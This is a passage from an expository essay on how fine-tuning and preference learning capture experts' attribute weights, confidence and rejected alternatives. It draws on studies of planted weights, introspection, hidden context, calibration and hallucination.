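At a correlation of 0.8, a model that had learned Q's weights, which are the exact reverse of P's, would match 92% of P's choices. Most developers would be happy with that score on a held-out test.

Accuracy is better evidence about the weights when the test cases involve trade-offs. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied language models' choices between two options, keeping only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute. They fitted weights to the models' choices and found that an equal-weight rule was 11% less accurate at predicting new choices. We would expect this gap from the table, because the researchers had removed all the easy pairs.

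Accuracy and weights can even move in opposite directions. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 language models that judged which of two replies was better. Each judge gave an overall verdict on about 50,000 pairs and compared the replies on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. The researchers used regression to find the weights that best predicted each judge's verdicts from its attribute comparisons, then tried to bring the judges closer to a set of reference verdicts.

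When Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was given a rubric with six criteria, its agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 63.8% to 66.8%. But the similarity between its fitted weights and the target weights fell from 58.9 to 54.2, on a scale where 100 means identical proportions. Accuracy and similarity both rose for the other three judges in this test, so Qwen3.5-4B may be unusual. Its result still shows that a model can become more accurate while its weights move further from the target.

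### What choices identify

Choices can nevertheless reveal a good deal about weights if the pairs are varied enough. Suppose P chooses between two manuscripts by comparing their totals, but with random errors of size t. With a logistic distribution for the errors, the probability that P picks the first manuscript is:

σ((a × lead in originality + b × lead in rigour) / t)

Here a and b are P's attribute weights, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Manuscript A is 4 points ahead of B on originality and 4 points behind on rigour, and at t = 1 P picks it with probability 0.83, as before. Manuscript C is 4 points ahead of D on both attributes, so its total is 4.0 higher and P picks it with probability 0.98.

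A researcher who knew only these two probabilities could work backwards. Reversing the logistic function turns 0.83 into 1.6 and 0.98 into 4.0, which gives two equations:

4a − 4b = 1.6

4a + 4b = 4.0

The solution is a = 0.7 and b = 0.3.

Now suppose that P has the same priorities but is twice as erratic, so that t = 2. P picks A over B with probability 0.69 and C over D with probability 0.88. A researcher who assumed that t was 1 would get weights of 0.35 and 0.15. The ratio is still 7 to 3, but both weights are half as large. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with t = 2 give the same probabilities for every pair of manuscripts as weights of 0.35 and 0.15 with t = 1. A researcher can therefore identify the ratio of the weights from P's choices but not their scale, and so can't tell an editor who cares a great deal but chooses erratically from one who cares half as much but chooses more consistently.

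This matters for comparing editors, though not for predicting P's choices. If regression gives P weights twice as large as those of another editor with the same priorities, P may have stronger preferences or may just be more consistent. Requiring each editor's weights to add up to 1, as the editors' example does, removes the difference in size without showing what caused it.

Researchers can estimate even the ratio of the weights only if the attributes vary separately. If every pair in the file were like C and D, with equal leads on both attributes, they could estimate only the sum of the weights. If the attributes are imperfectly correlated, unlimited data would settle the ratio, but a realistic amount may not. In an ordinary regression with a correlation of 0.8 between originality and rigour, estimating the difference between the two weights as precisely as their sum takes nine times as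 many cases.

P's mistakes help the researcher estimate P's weights, as long as the mistakes follow the logistic pattern. If P never made any, each pair would show only which side of a line the weights fall on, and the researcher would have to narrow the range of possible weights one pair at a time.

### Pooling several experts

Scale is a bigger problem when a developer combines the choices of several experts. Suppose that 60% of a journal's reviewers value manuscript E at 6 and manuscript F at 5, while the other 40% value E at 1 and F at 9. F has the higher average value, 6.6 against 4.0. But if each reviewer picks the manuscript they value more, E wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on those comparisons will score E higher. The file doesn't record that most reviewers only slightly prefer E while the others much prefer F.

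If the reviewers make errors, some of this information reaches the reward model. With t = 1, the majority pick E only 73% of the time, because they consider the two manuscripts nearly equal, and the minority almost never pick it. E then wins 44% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores F higher. With t = 0.5, E wins 53% and the reward model scores E higher. The reviewers value the manuscripts the same way in both cases, so the result depends on how careful they are.

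Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data, such as a reviewer's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training on preference pairs ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up.

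Under the Borda count, adding a third option can change the order of the first two. Suppose the journal adds manuscript G, which every reviewer values at 2, and the reviewers make no errors. E beats F in 60% of comparisons and G in 60%, for an average of 60%. F beats E in only 40% but beats G every time, for an average of 70%. A reward model trained on all three manuscripts will score F above E, although the reviewers' opinions of E and F haven't changed and most still prefer E.

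Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by their average value. In the reviewers' example, if the minority valued F at 2, they would still prefer it to E, so the comparisons between E and F would be the same, but F's average would be 3.8, below E's 4.0. The options' scores do end up in the same order as their average values if hidden context shifts people's values in a similarly random way for every option.

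The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority need the information badly. If the company trains the chatbot on its users' comparisons of answers, the chatbot will learn to leave the grant out, although mentioning it does much more good than harm.

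Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which people had compared pairs of replies. They had judged half of the pairs on which reply was more helpful and half on which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model. The people who wrote the instructions for the comparisons knew which consideration counted in each one, but the combined data didn't include that information.

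Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that hidden context affects the reply. In the Anthropic data, this method attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context in the combined file, compared with 11% and 23% in the separate halves. The researchers could also penalise replies with a wide range, and one version of this penalty reduced the share of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at judging helpfulness.

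This is a good way to detect that a file mixes different standards, but it doesn't separate them. Two groups of reviewers who firmly disagree can produce the same range of scores as one group that keeps changing its mind. If the developer plans for it before collecting the choices, it is much easier to record who made each one and estimate each person's weights separately.

### Planting known weights in a model

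Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented their experts so that they would know the right weights. Each of the 100 characters chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five numerical attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all. The training examples never included the weights.

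The researchers next had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn attribute weights from answers alone. The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense couldn't help the model predict his choices. Weighting every attribute equally wouldn't have helped either, because about half of the planted weights were negative. But fine-tuning on a real editor's decisions would be harder. In this experiment, the models received the attributes as numbers, the characters followed linear rules without making mistakes, and each prompt named the character. The correlation also measures only the relative sizes of the weights, which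 is all that choices could have revealed. And the researchers estimated the models' weights by fitting a formula to a judge's decisions, so Hoffman's warning applies to GPT-4o as much as to a clinician.

Plunkett and colleagues also prompted each model to imagine making a choice as a character such as Macbeth and to report, from −100 to 100, how heavily it weighted each attribute. They asked ten times for each character, always in a new conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its choices and infer the weights from them. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models were actually using was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the researchers put the same questions to the models before fine-tuning them on the characters' choices. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models' reports weren't just guesses about what people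 usually want.

The models' choices therefore matched the planted weights more closely than their reports did. Further training narrowed this gap. The researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about new characters with no planted weights also became more accurate, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

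It isn't clear how the models produce these reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning may have stored facts about the models' own preferences, which they can retrieve without monitoring how they decide. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. The distinction matters for the study of introspection but less for someone who wants to copy an expert, because either way the model learned something about the weights from choices alone and could put it into words.

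Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models whose internals researchers can inspect. They left each model's own parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Models of every size they tried, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, eventually made choices that matched the planted weights well, with correlations of about 0.9. Only the largest began to report its weights accurately, and the reports from the 4-billion and 8-billion models correlated negatively with the weights those models were using. The researchers have no explanation for this.

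The timing was also surprising. In one run with the largest model, the researchers compared two saved versions, one from early in training and one from later:

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's choices with the planted weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of the model's reports with its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained the model on reports. A developer who looked only at the model's choices would have seen a modest improvement and might have stopped training while the model could use its weights but not yet describe them.

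Atkinson and colleagues then looked for differences inside the two versions. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they removed the adapter from these layers a few at a time. The results suggested that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it is available before the layers that put things into words. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its weights and trained a new adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The model's reports became much more accurate.

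They also trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on a single new character, so that both members chose well but only one reported accurately. For each adapter, they measured how much every component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. The scores varied a lot within each group, so this test can't establish whether an individual model reports accurately.

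This is some evidence that a fine-tuned model can meet the most demanding standard for learning a judgment, which requires internal quantities that play the same role as the expert's. The same stored information seems to drive both the model's choices and its reports. But the researchers didn't run the experiment that would be decisive for editor P, which is to find a particular quantity that stands for, say, ceiling height and show that changing it makes the model choose like someone with a different weight.

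### Asking a model what mattered most

Freedman and Toni found a similar gap between choices and reports in models not fine-tuned for the task. They tested eight model settings from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B. In one task, a model was given a rating of low, medium or high for each drug's efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and was asked which drug would give patients the better five-year outcome. It then named the attribute that had mattered most in its choice. The other tasks were about public policy and software.

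For each task and setting, the researchers fitted weights to the model's choices on 400 problems. These weights predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems. To find which attribute mattered most in a particular choice, the researchers multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute, then picked the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice. The model named the same attribute 61.0% of the time.

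That is better than naming one of the four attributes at random, which would be right a quarter of the time. It is less impressive because a model could guess only among the attributes on which its chosen option was ahead. There were never more than three of these, so a random guess among them would be right at least a third of the time whenever the fitted weights predicted the choice correctly.

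Some of the mismatches are probably harmless. If safety contributes 1.1 to a choice and efficacy contributes 1.0, a model that names efficacy has hardly made a mistake. The named attribute differed from the fitted one 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest together, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the packaging, the models named symmetry in only about 0.3% of cases.

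The remaining mismatches could be errors in the fitted weights instead of errors in the models' reports. Freedman and Toni checked this on 314 cases in which the fitted weights and the model's report pointed to different attributes, deleting one attribute at a time from the problem. Deleting the attribute indicated by the fitted weights changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the reported attribute. So the fitted weights were usually the better guide, although the reported attribute often mattered too.

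These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, who also found that models could describe their ordinary preferences only roughly before any training on reports. But Freedman and Toni's experiment provides no evidence about fine-tuning on expert answers, because it studied the models' own preferences.

### Choices with no list of attributes

The experiments with planted weights gave the models five attributes for every option, but manuscripts don't come with such a list. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student likes small classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet. Nothing in a standard preference model makes one explanation more plausible than the other. In the paper's experiments, a language model represented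 each option as a list of 4,096 numbers, and each participant made only 20 choices, so a huge number of different weightings would fit those choices perfectly.

The researchers get the list from a language model, which gives reasons for choosing each option in many sample pairs and then condenses these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" and "humor intensity" for films. The researchers then find the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best matches each dimension, and estimate only ten weights for each person.

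The researchers tested the method on choices between films and on moral dilemmas, with about 450 people in each experiment. Compared with ten random directions, the named dimensions improved predictions of a person's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This supports the idea that pretraining teaches language models something useful about what people care about. However, the ten directions along which the options varied most, which have no names or obvious meanings, did about as well as the named dimensions for films, though somewhat worse for dilemmas. The names may therefore not be what improved the predictions.

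Cao and colleagues studied the same problem by separating how a judge compares two replies on each attribute from how much weight it gives that attribute. After they excluded two unreliable judges, pairs of model judges that disagreed about which reply was better still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven people showed a similar pattern on a small set of deliberately chosen disputes, agreeing on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall verdicts. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the weights, as it does between P and Q. Agreement was lower on some attributes, including factual accuracy, where model judges that disagreed overall agreed only 64.2% of the time.

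If judges mostly notice the same things, a developer might not need to retrain the whole model. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and used the reference verdicts to learn new weights for them. This worked better than fine-tuning for all four models they tested when they used 256 verdicts from each source of data, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four with the full training set of about 35,000. The researchers suggest that a verdict shows which reply should win, but not whether the judge misread an attribute or weighted it wrongly. Keeping the comparisons fixed rules out misreading in advance, which helps when there are only a few verdicts. A fine-tuned model given many verdicts can also learn things that a fixed list of attributes and a weighted sum leave out.

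Another option is to show people the weights and ask them to correct them. Some of Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants saw a few inferences after every choice, such as a love of emotional films, and could keep or delete each one. These corrections improved predictions for moral dilemmas by a further 4.5 percentage points. They made no detectable difference to predictions for films, but people still clearly preferred the descriptions of their taste that included their corrections. So even if editor P agreed with a list of weights, the journal would still need to test those weights on manuscripts like A and B.

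## Confidence: how sure the expert was

A model could learn editor P's attribute weights exactly and still not learn how sure P was, because the training file records "reject" both for a near miss like manuscript B and for a clear failure like D. A language model gives a probability to every answer, but that probability usually measures how often the experts in the file gave that answer to cases the model can't tell apart, rather than how confident an expert was.

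### How often and how sure

Suppose 100 radiologists look at the same scan, and each must write "malignant" or "benign". In one version of the story, every radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance of malignancy, so all 100 write "malignant". In another, 60 are certain that the scan shows a malignant tumour and 40 are certain that it doesn't. If n of the 100 labels are "malignant" and the model gives that answer a probability of p, the total loss is:

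loss = −n log p − (100 − n) log(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when p = n/100. Training therefore pushes the model towards 100% in the first version, even though no expert was more than 60% sure, and towards 60% in the second, even though every expert was certain.

| | Share who write "malignant" | Average probability they give to malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 are 60% sure of "malignant" | 100% | 60% |
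| 60 are certain of "malignant", 40 of "benign" | 60% | 60% |

Asking the radiologists for probabilities and averaging their answers would correct the first figure, but then the two groups would look identical. A developer who wants to tell the groups apart has to keep each radiologist's answer.

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 60% of the answers given a probability of 60% should be right. But "right" can mean that an expert would give the same answer or that the patient has the disease. The 100% is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of what another such radiologist would write, but if the radiologists' own 60% was accurate, it is far too high as a prediction of what a biopsy would find. Similarly, a model could be well calibrated about which tier of journal will publish a paper and badly calibrated about whether the paper is good. A held-out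 test with expert labels can check only the model's predictions of experts.

Agreement among 100 experts should make us more confident than one expert's opinion if each expert had separate evidence. But 100 radiologists who were each right 60% of the time, and whose errors were independent, would split about 60 to 40. If all 100 agree, that suggests they reasoned from the same ambiguous shadow, in which case the other 99 opinions add little to the first.

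Hard labels preserve some doubt when doubt makes an expert inconsistent. If P's totals vary from day to day with logistic errors of size 1, P accepts manuscripts like B about 48% of the time and manuscripts like D about 9% of the time. A model that saw enough of both could learn those rates. The radiologists in the first group are unsure but consistent, because each always writes down the more likely diagnosis. We usually want experts to be consistent, but consistency makes their doubts harder to recover.

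### The most probable answer is a vote

A developer still has to turn the model's probabilities into answers, usually by setting a temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answers. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "malignant" a probability of 60% writes it 60% of the time. At 0.5 it writes it 69% of the time, and at 0.1, 98%. Close to zero, it always gives its most probable answer. If its probabilities match how often experts gave each answer, this will be the experts' most common answer.

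In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this to explain how a model can outperform the people it imitates. They first prove that, at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator of a pool of experts can't beat the best of them. Its answers are random draws from the experts' answers, so its average score is the average of theirs. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given case.

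Sampling at a low temperature can make a model more accurate than the experts it was trained on. For example, suppose two doctors choose among ten diagnoses. Each is always right in one specialty and guesses at random in the other's, and half of the cases fall in each specialty, so each doctor is right 55% of the time. A model trained on both doctors' answers gives the right diagnosis a probability of 55% in every case and each wrong one 5%. At a temperature of 1, the model is right as often as the doctors, but at a temperature close to zero it is always right.

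To test the idea, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on text records of human chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The records listed the moves and the result but not the ratings, and nobody told the models the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third didn't surpass the players in its training data.

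The researchers' explanation is that weaker players make more varied mistakes. In common positions, moves varied less in the files that included stronger players. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Voting removes only the mistakes that players don't share. Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues claim only that the models filtered out errors, and say they have no evidence that a low temperature produces new ideas.

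The result resembles the older finding that formulas fitted to clinicians' judgments could be more accurate than the clinicians. That is useful for improving diagnoses, but voting removes any information about doubt that the probabilities still contained, because a 60 to 40 split and a unanimous verdict now produce the same answer every time. And if the 40 radiologists wrote "benign" because they had seen a test result that the other 60 hadn't, voting selects the answer of the less informed group.

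### What the expert knew

How confident someone should be depends on what they know. Suppose a radiologist compares today's scan with one from three years ago, finds the same shadow unchanged, and is almost certain that it's harmless. The training file contains only today's scan and the word "benign". Now suppose ten patients have current scans that look the same, but their earlier images show that seven cases are benign and three malignant. Anyone who sees only the current scans should give "benign" a probability of 70%, and training on enough cases like these pushes a model toward that figure. The radiologist wasn't 70% sure about any of the ten, because the earlier images, which the file leaves out, showed which cases were benign.

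Written replies can also fail to show a model's uncertainty. The radiologist who has seen the earlier scan writes "This is benign". A model trained on such replies may write "This is benign" 70% of the time and "This is malignant" the other 30%, but never "probably", because the radiologist had no reason to write it. The model's probabilities would be calibrated, but a patient who read only one reply would see no sign of doubt. *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) argues more generally that a model trained by imitation will be overconfident if it has less knowledge than the person it imitates, and underconfident if it has more.

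*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how a large US hospital ran into this problem. The researchers spent 11 months observing its radiology department while the department's managers, most of whom also read scans, evaluated five diagnostic tools. All five had high reported accuracy but disappointed the managers in the hospital's own trials.

When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the labels recorded the experts' conclusions, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "know-what", but left out the practices that make those conclusions reliable, which they call "know-how". A radiologist who is unsure can look at earlier images, order another kind of scan or phone a colleague. One tool judged breast lesions from two cropped ultrasound images, with none of the patient's other clinical information. For another tool, radiologists labelled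 mammograms without looking at earlier images, which the profession regards as malpractice. The developers had wanted people and software to use the same information so that the comparison would be fair.

The developers' choice has some merit, because a radiologist who sees only what the model sees has doubts that the model could in principle learn to reproduce. But the labels then no longer show how a radiologist judges a case in practice. Lebovitz and colleagues also list biopsy results as the basis of that tool's training labels, so the missing images may have affected the comparison with radiologists more than the training.

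Combining several experts' labels can also lose information about how much they disagreed. The developers of a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray averaged the estimates of three radiologists. Estimates of 10, 11 and 12 years would produce the same label as three estimates of 11. The hospital's managers had no outside check on their own labels for this task either, and one admitted having no idea how good the experts were. They still decided to explore the tool further, partly because existing methods were so uncertain.

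The study covered one hospital and can't separate the effect of missing know-how from other reasons a tool might fail in a new place. For example, the tool that outlined brain tumours was trained on clean research images, while the hospital's were messier. The study does show that developers and buyers treated the labels as facts when the people who produced such labels did not.

### Training on answers the model doesn't know

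A model may also not know a fact that the expert remembers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that this is one way fine-tuning produces hallucinations, or confident false statements. The Decoder reports his example of a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, which is *Solo*. If the model didn't learn the name in pretraining, training it on the correct answer teaches it to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. The people who write training examples can't easily avoid this, because they usually don't know what the model knows.

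The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated and extended Schulman's argument as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning to training on demonstrations. Because reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, the developer can make unfounded guesses costly. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering pays on average only when:

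p > c / (1 + c)

If c is 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, but if c is 0, it loses nothing by guessing. The computer scientist Santosh Vempala argues in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that current post-training also encourages guessing, because it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. So reinforcement learning helps only if the developer sets the rewards properly and has some way to check which answers are true.

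In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about unknown facts on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each factual question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

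The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many unknown facts it had learned. A line fitted to the results implies that learning a whole file of known facts would add 7.3 points to test accuracy, while learning one of unknown facts would subtract 8.3. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training file. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

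Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Another remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a file where half the facts were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training no longer reduced it. But the model now answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell from 43% to about 36%.

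It would also be a mistake to train only on facts the model already got right every time. Training on facts it got right only some of the time led to higher test accuracy (43.6% compared with 40.5%).

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the harm in other models but doubt the earlier explanation. They tested a model on facts that it had known before fine-tuning and that weren't in the training file. Its accuracy reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the file contained only facts the model already knew.

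The harm from learning new facts depends on what the facts are about, which would be surprising if the cause were a habit of making things up. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds perfectly. A million facts about city-like names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but facts about codes never reduced it by more than 4. With 10,000 facts, replacing more of each city-like name with code progressively reduced the loss, from 10.3 points to 2.1 for pure codes.

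New facts therefore seem to harm the model mostly by interfering with its memory of similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier saved version of itself, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well.

This is strong evidence against the explanation Gekhman and colleagues favoured, but weaker evidence against Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas Schulman was concerned with questions it never could have answered. A model might also learn to invent answers about codes without doing the same for cities. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Schulman's claim. It found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar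 question, its reply resembles the replies paired with unfamiliar questions in the training data. Training on confident answers would then encourage confident errors, while including some "I don't know" replies would encourage the model to say that it doesn't know.

Files written by specialists are especially prone to this problem, because developers usually hire specialists for knowledge the model lacks. A developer can at least test the model first, as Gekhman and colleagues did, to find out which of the experts' answers are new to it.

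### Ways to record confidence

The simplest way to find out how sure P was is to ask. If P reports being 80% sure that a manuscript deserves acceptance, the developer can use that figure as a soft label, so that the loss is lowest when the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.8. Even if P's confidence is poorly calibrated, a developer who wants the model to copy P should keep the 0.8. A developer who wants the model to predict which papers are good should compare P's past estimates with how those papers turned out and adjust the label for any difference.

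More often, developers make soft labels by counting several people's hard labels. The best-known example is CIFAR-10H, which Joshua Peterson and colleagues released in 2019. It contains about fifty people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Models trained on the proportions of people who chose each label performed better on unfamiliar images than models trained on single labels. But a photograph that everyone thinks is probably a cat would still be labelled 100% cat, because the proportions reflect doubt only when an unclear image leads people to give different answers. Small panels also give crude proportions. If 20% of radiologists would disagree with a diagnosis, a panel of three would still be unanimous about half the time.

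A developer can make soft labels without measuring how unsure people were, either by taking the labels from another model or by spreading a single rating into a bell-shaped range of probabilities. In the second case, the developer chooses how much doubt to add.

For preference pairs, a developer can ask the expert how much better the preferred answer is. "Slightly better" might become a target probability of 60% and "much better" one of 95%, which correspond to score differences of 0.4 and 2.9 under the Bradley–Terry formula. These targets keep information that an ordinary preference pair loses, but they treat the size of a preference as if it were confidence. An editor can be certain that one manuscript is slightly better than another, or suspect that it is much better without being sure. To record both size and confidence, the developer has to ask about each separately.

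Response times can reveal doubt without asking anything. In a standard psychological account, the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance in favour of one is large enough to decide. Closer choices take longer. In its simplest form, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry formula and also predicts the average time for each choice:

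| Difference between P's totals | Chance that P picks the better manuscript | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (C and D) | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1.6 (A and B) | 83% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.00 |

If P picks the better manuscript in all three pairs, the recorded choices don't show which pair was hardest, but the time P took on each might. Timing would probably work better for quick, uniform tasks than for editing a journal, where the time also depends on the length of the paper and on interruptions. P might spend an hour on an easy rejection because the author is a student and P wants to write a kind letter.

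A developer can also train the model to state a probability with each answer and reward it for being calibrated. One suitable penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The penalty is smallest when q equals p. When p is 0.6, for example, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The developer still has to choose what counts as right. A model scored against biopsy results learns to estimate the chance of disease, while one scored against the labels of the 100 doubtful radiologists learns to state 100%. This method doesn't require experts to report their confidence, but without those reports it can't teach the model how confident they were.

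### What fine-tuning does to a model's confidence

Even a model that had sensible probabilities before fine-tuning may not have them afterwards. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores with six models on three tasks (translation, answering questions about a text, and school mathematics), making 216 combinations. Some scores use the probabilities the model gives to its own words. Others measure how well the model's answers agree when it answers several times with random parts of the network switched off.

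The study measured how well each score ranked a model's answers from worst to best. This is a looser standard than calibration in the usual sense, because a model can rank its answers perfectly while giving all of them probabilities that are too high. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 combinations (43 statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The paper concludes that the direction of the change can't be predicted.

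The nearly even split may be partly an artefact. Two of the scores are the average probability of the model's words and their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty that tends to be high when the probability is low. If entropy is reversed to measure confidence, the two scores should rise and fall together. In the reported results, they usually move in opposite directions by almost the same amount, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for one model on the question-answering task. We would expect this if the researchers hadn't reversed the entropy scores. The pattern is clearer for average probability alone, which ranked answers better after fine-tuning for all six models on question answering and five of the six on translation, but worse for four of the six on mathematics.

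Some of the change also comes from learning what the task is, because a model's output before fine-tuning may not be an attempt at the task. When the researchers instead measured the change from the end of the first pass through the training data to the end of training, 110 of the 216 combinations got worse, but only two significantly.

Before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. Afterwards it incorrectly answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability-based score rose between the first pass and the end of training for about half of the question-answering examples, even though the answers didn't improve. The researchers found that training raises the probabilities of most outputs, good or bad. They also found that confidence was slightly higher for examples that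 resembled the training data on two of the three tasks.

Confidence scores based on agreement between repeated answers tended to be too low, falling on answers that had improved. A developer who switched to these scores to avoid overconfidence could therefore end up with a model that seems less sure than it should be.

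## Rejected alternatives: what the expert decided against

An expert who records an answer and a confidence hasn't recorded what the other possibilities were. Suppose an editor rejects a manuscript but could have accepted it, asked for revisions or recommended another journal. Asking for revisions is a rejected alternative only if the editor considered it and decided that the authors couldn't fix the paper. The editor may instead never have thought of revisions, or may have found revisions and rejection equally reasonable and just picked one.

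Supervised fine-tuning treats the three cases alike. It pushes up the raw score for "reject" and pushes down the score for every other answer, with a strength equal to the probability the model currently gives that answer. If the model gives "revise" a probability of 0.30, the downward push is 0.30 whether P ruled out revisions, forgot about them or liked them as much as rejection.

The difference matters for later manuscripts. If P decided against revisions because nobody could repair the data, then a similar paper with repairable data should get a different verdict. If P never thought of revisions, we can't tell from the verdict on B when P would recommend them. And if P thought the two answers were equally good, a model that recommends revisions hasn't made a mistake.

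### How much a record can carry

One way to compare records is to count the forms each could have taken. A record with N equally likely forms carries log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| What the expert records | Possible records | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers is better | 2 | 1 bit |
| The best of four answers | 4 | 2 bits |
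| The best and second best of four, in order | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| A full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits |

These are maximums, and real records usually carry less information. If P rejects 90% of manuscripts and divides the rest evenly among the other three verdicts, the average verdict carries only about 0.6 bits. The count also doesn't measure whether anyone needs the information. P could spend ten minutes deciding which of two clearly unpublishable papers is worse, and the result would add one bit to the file.

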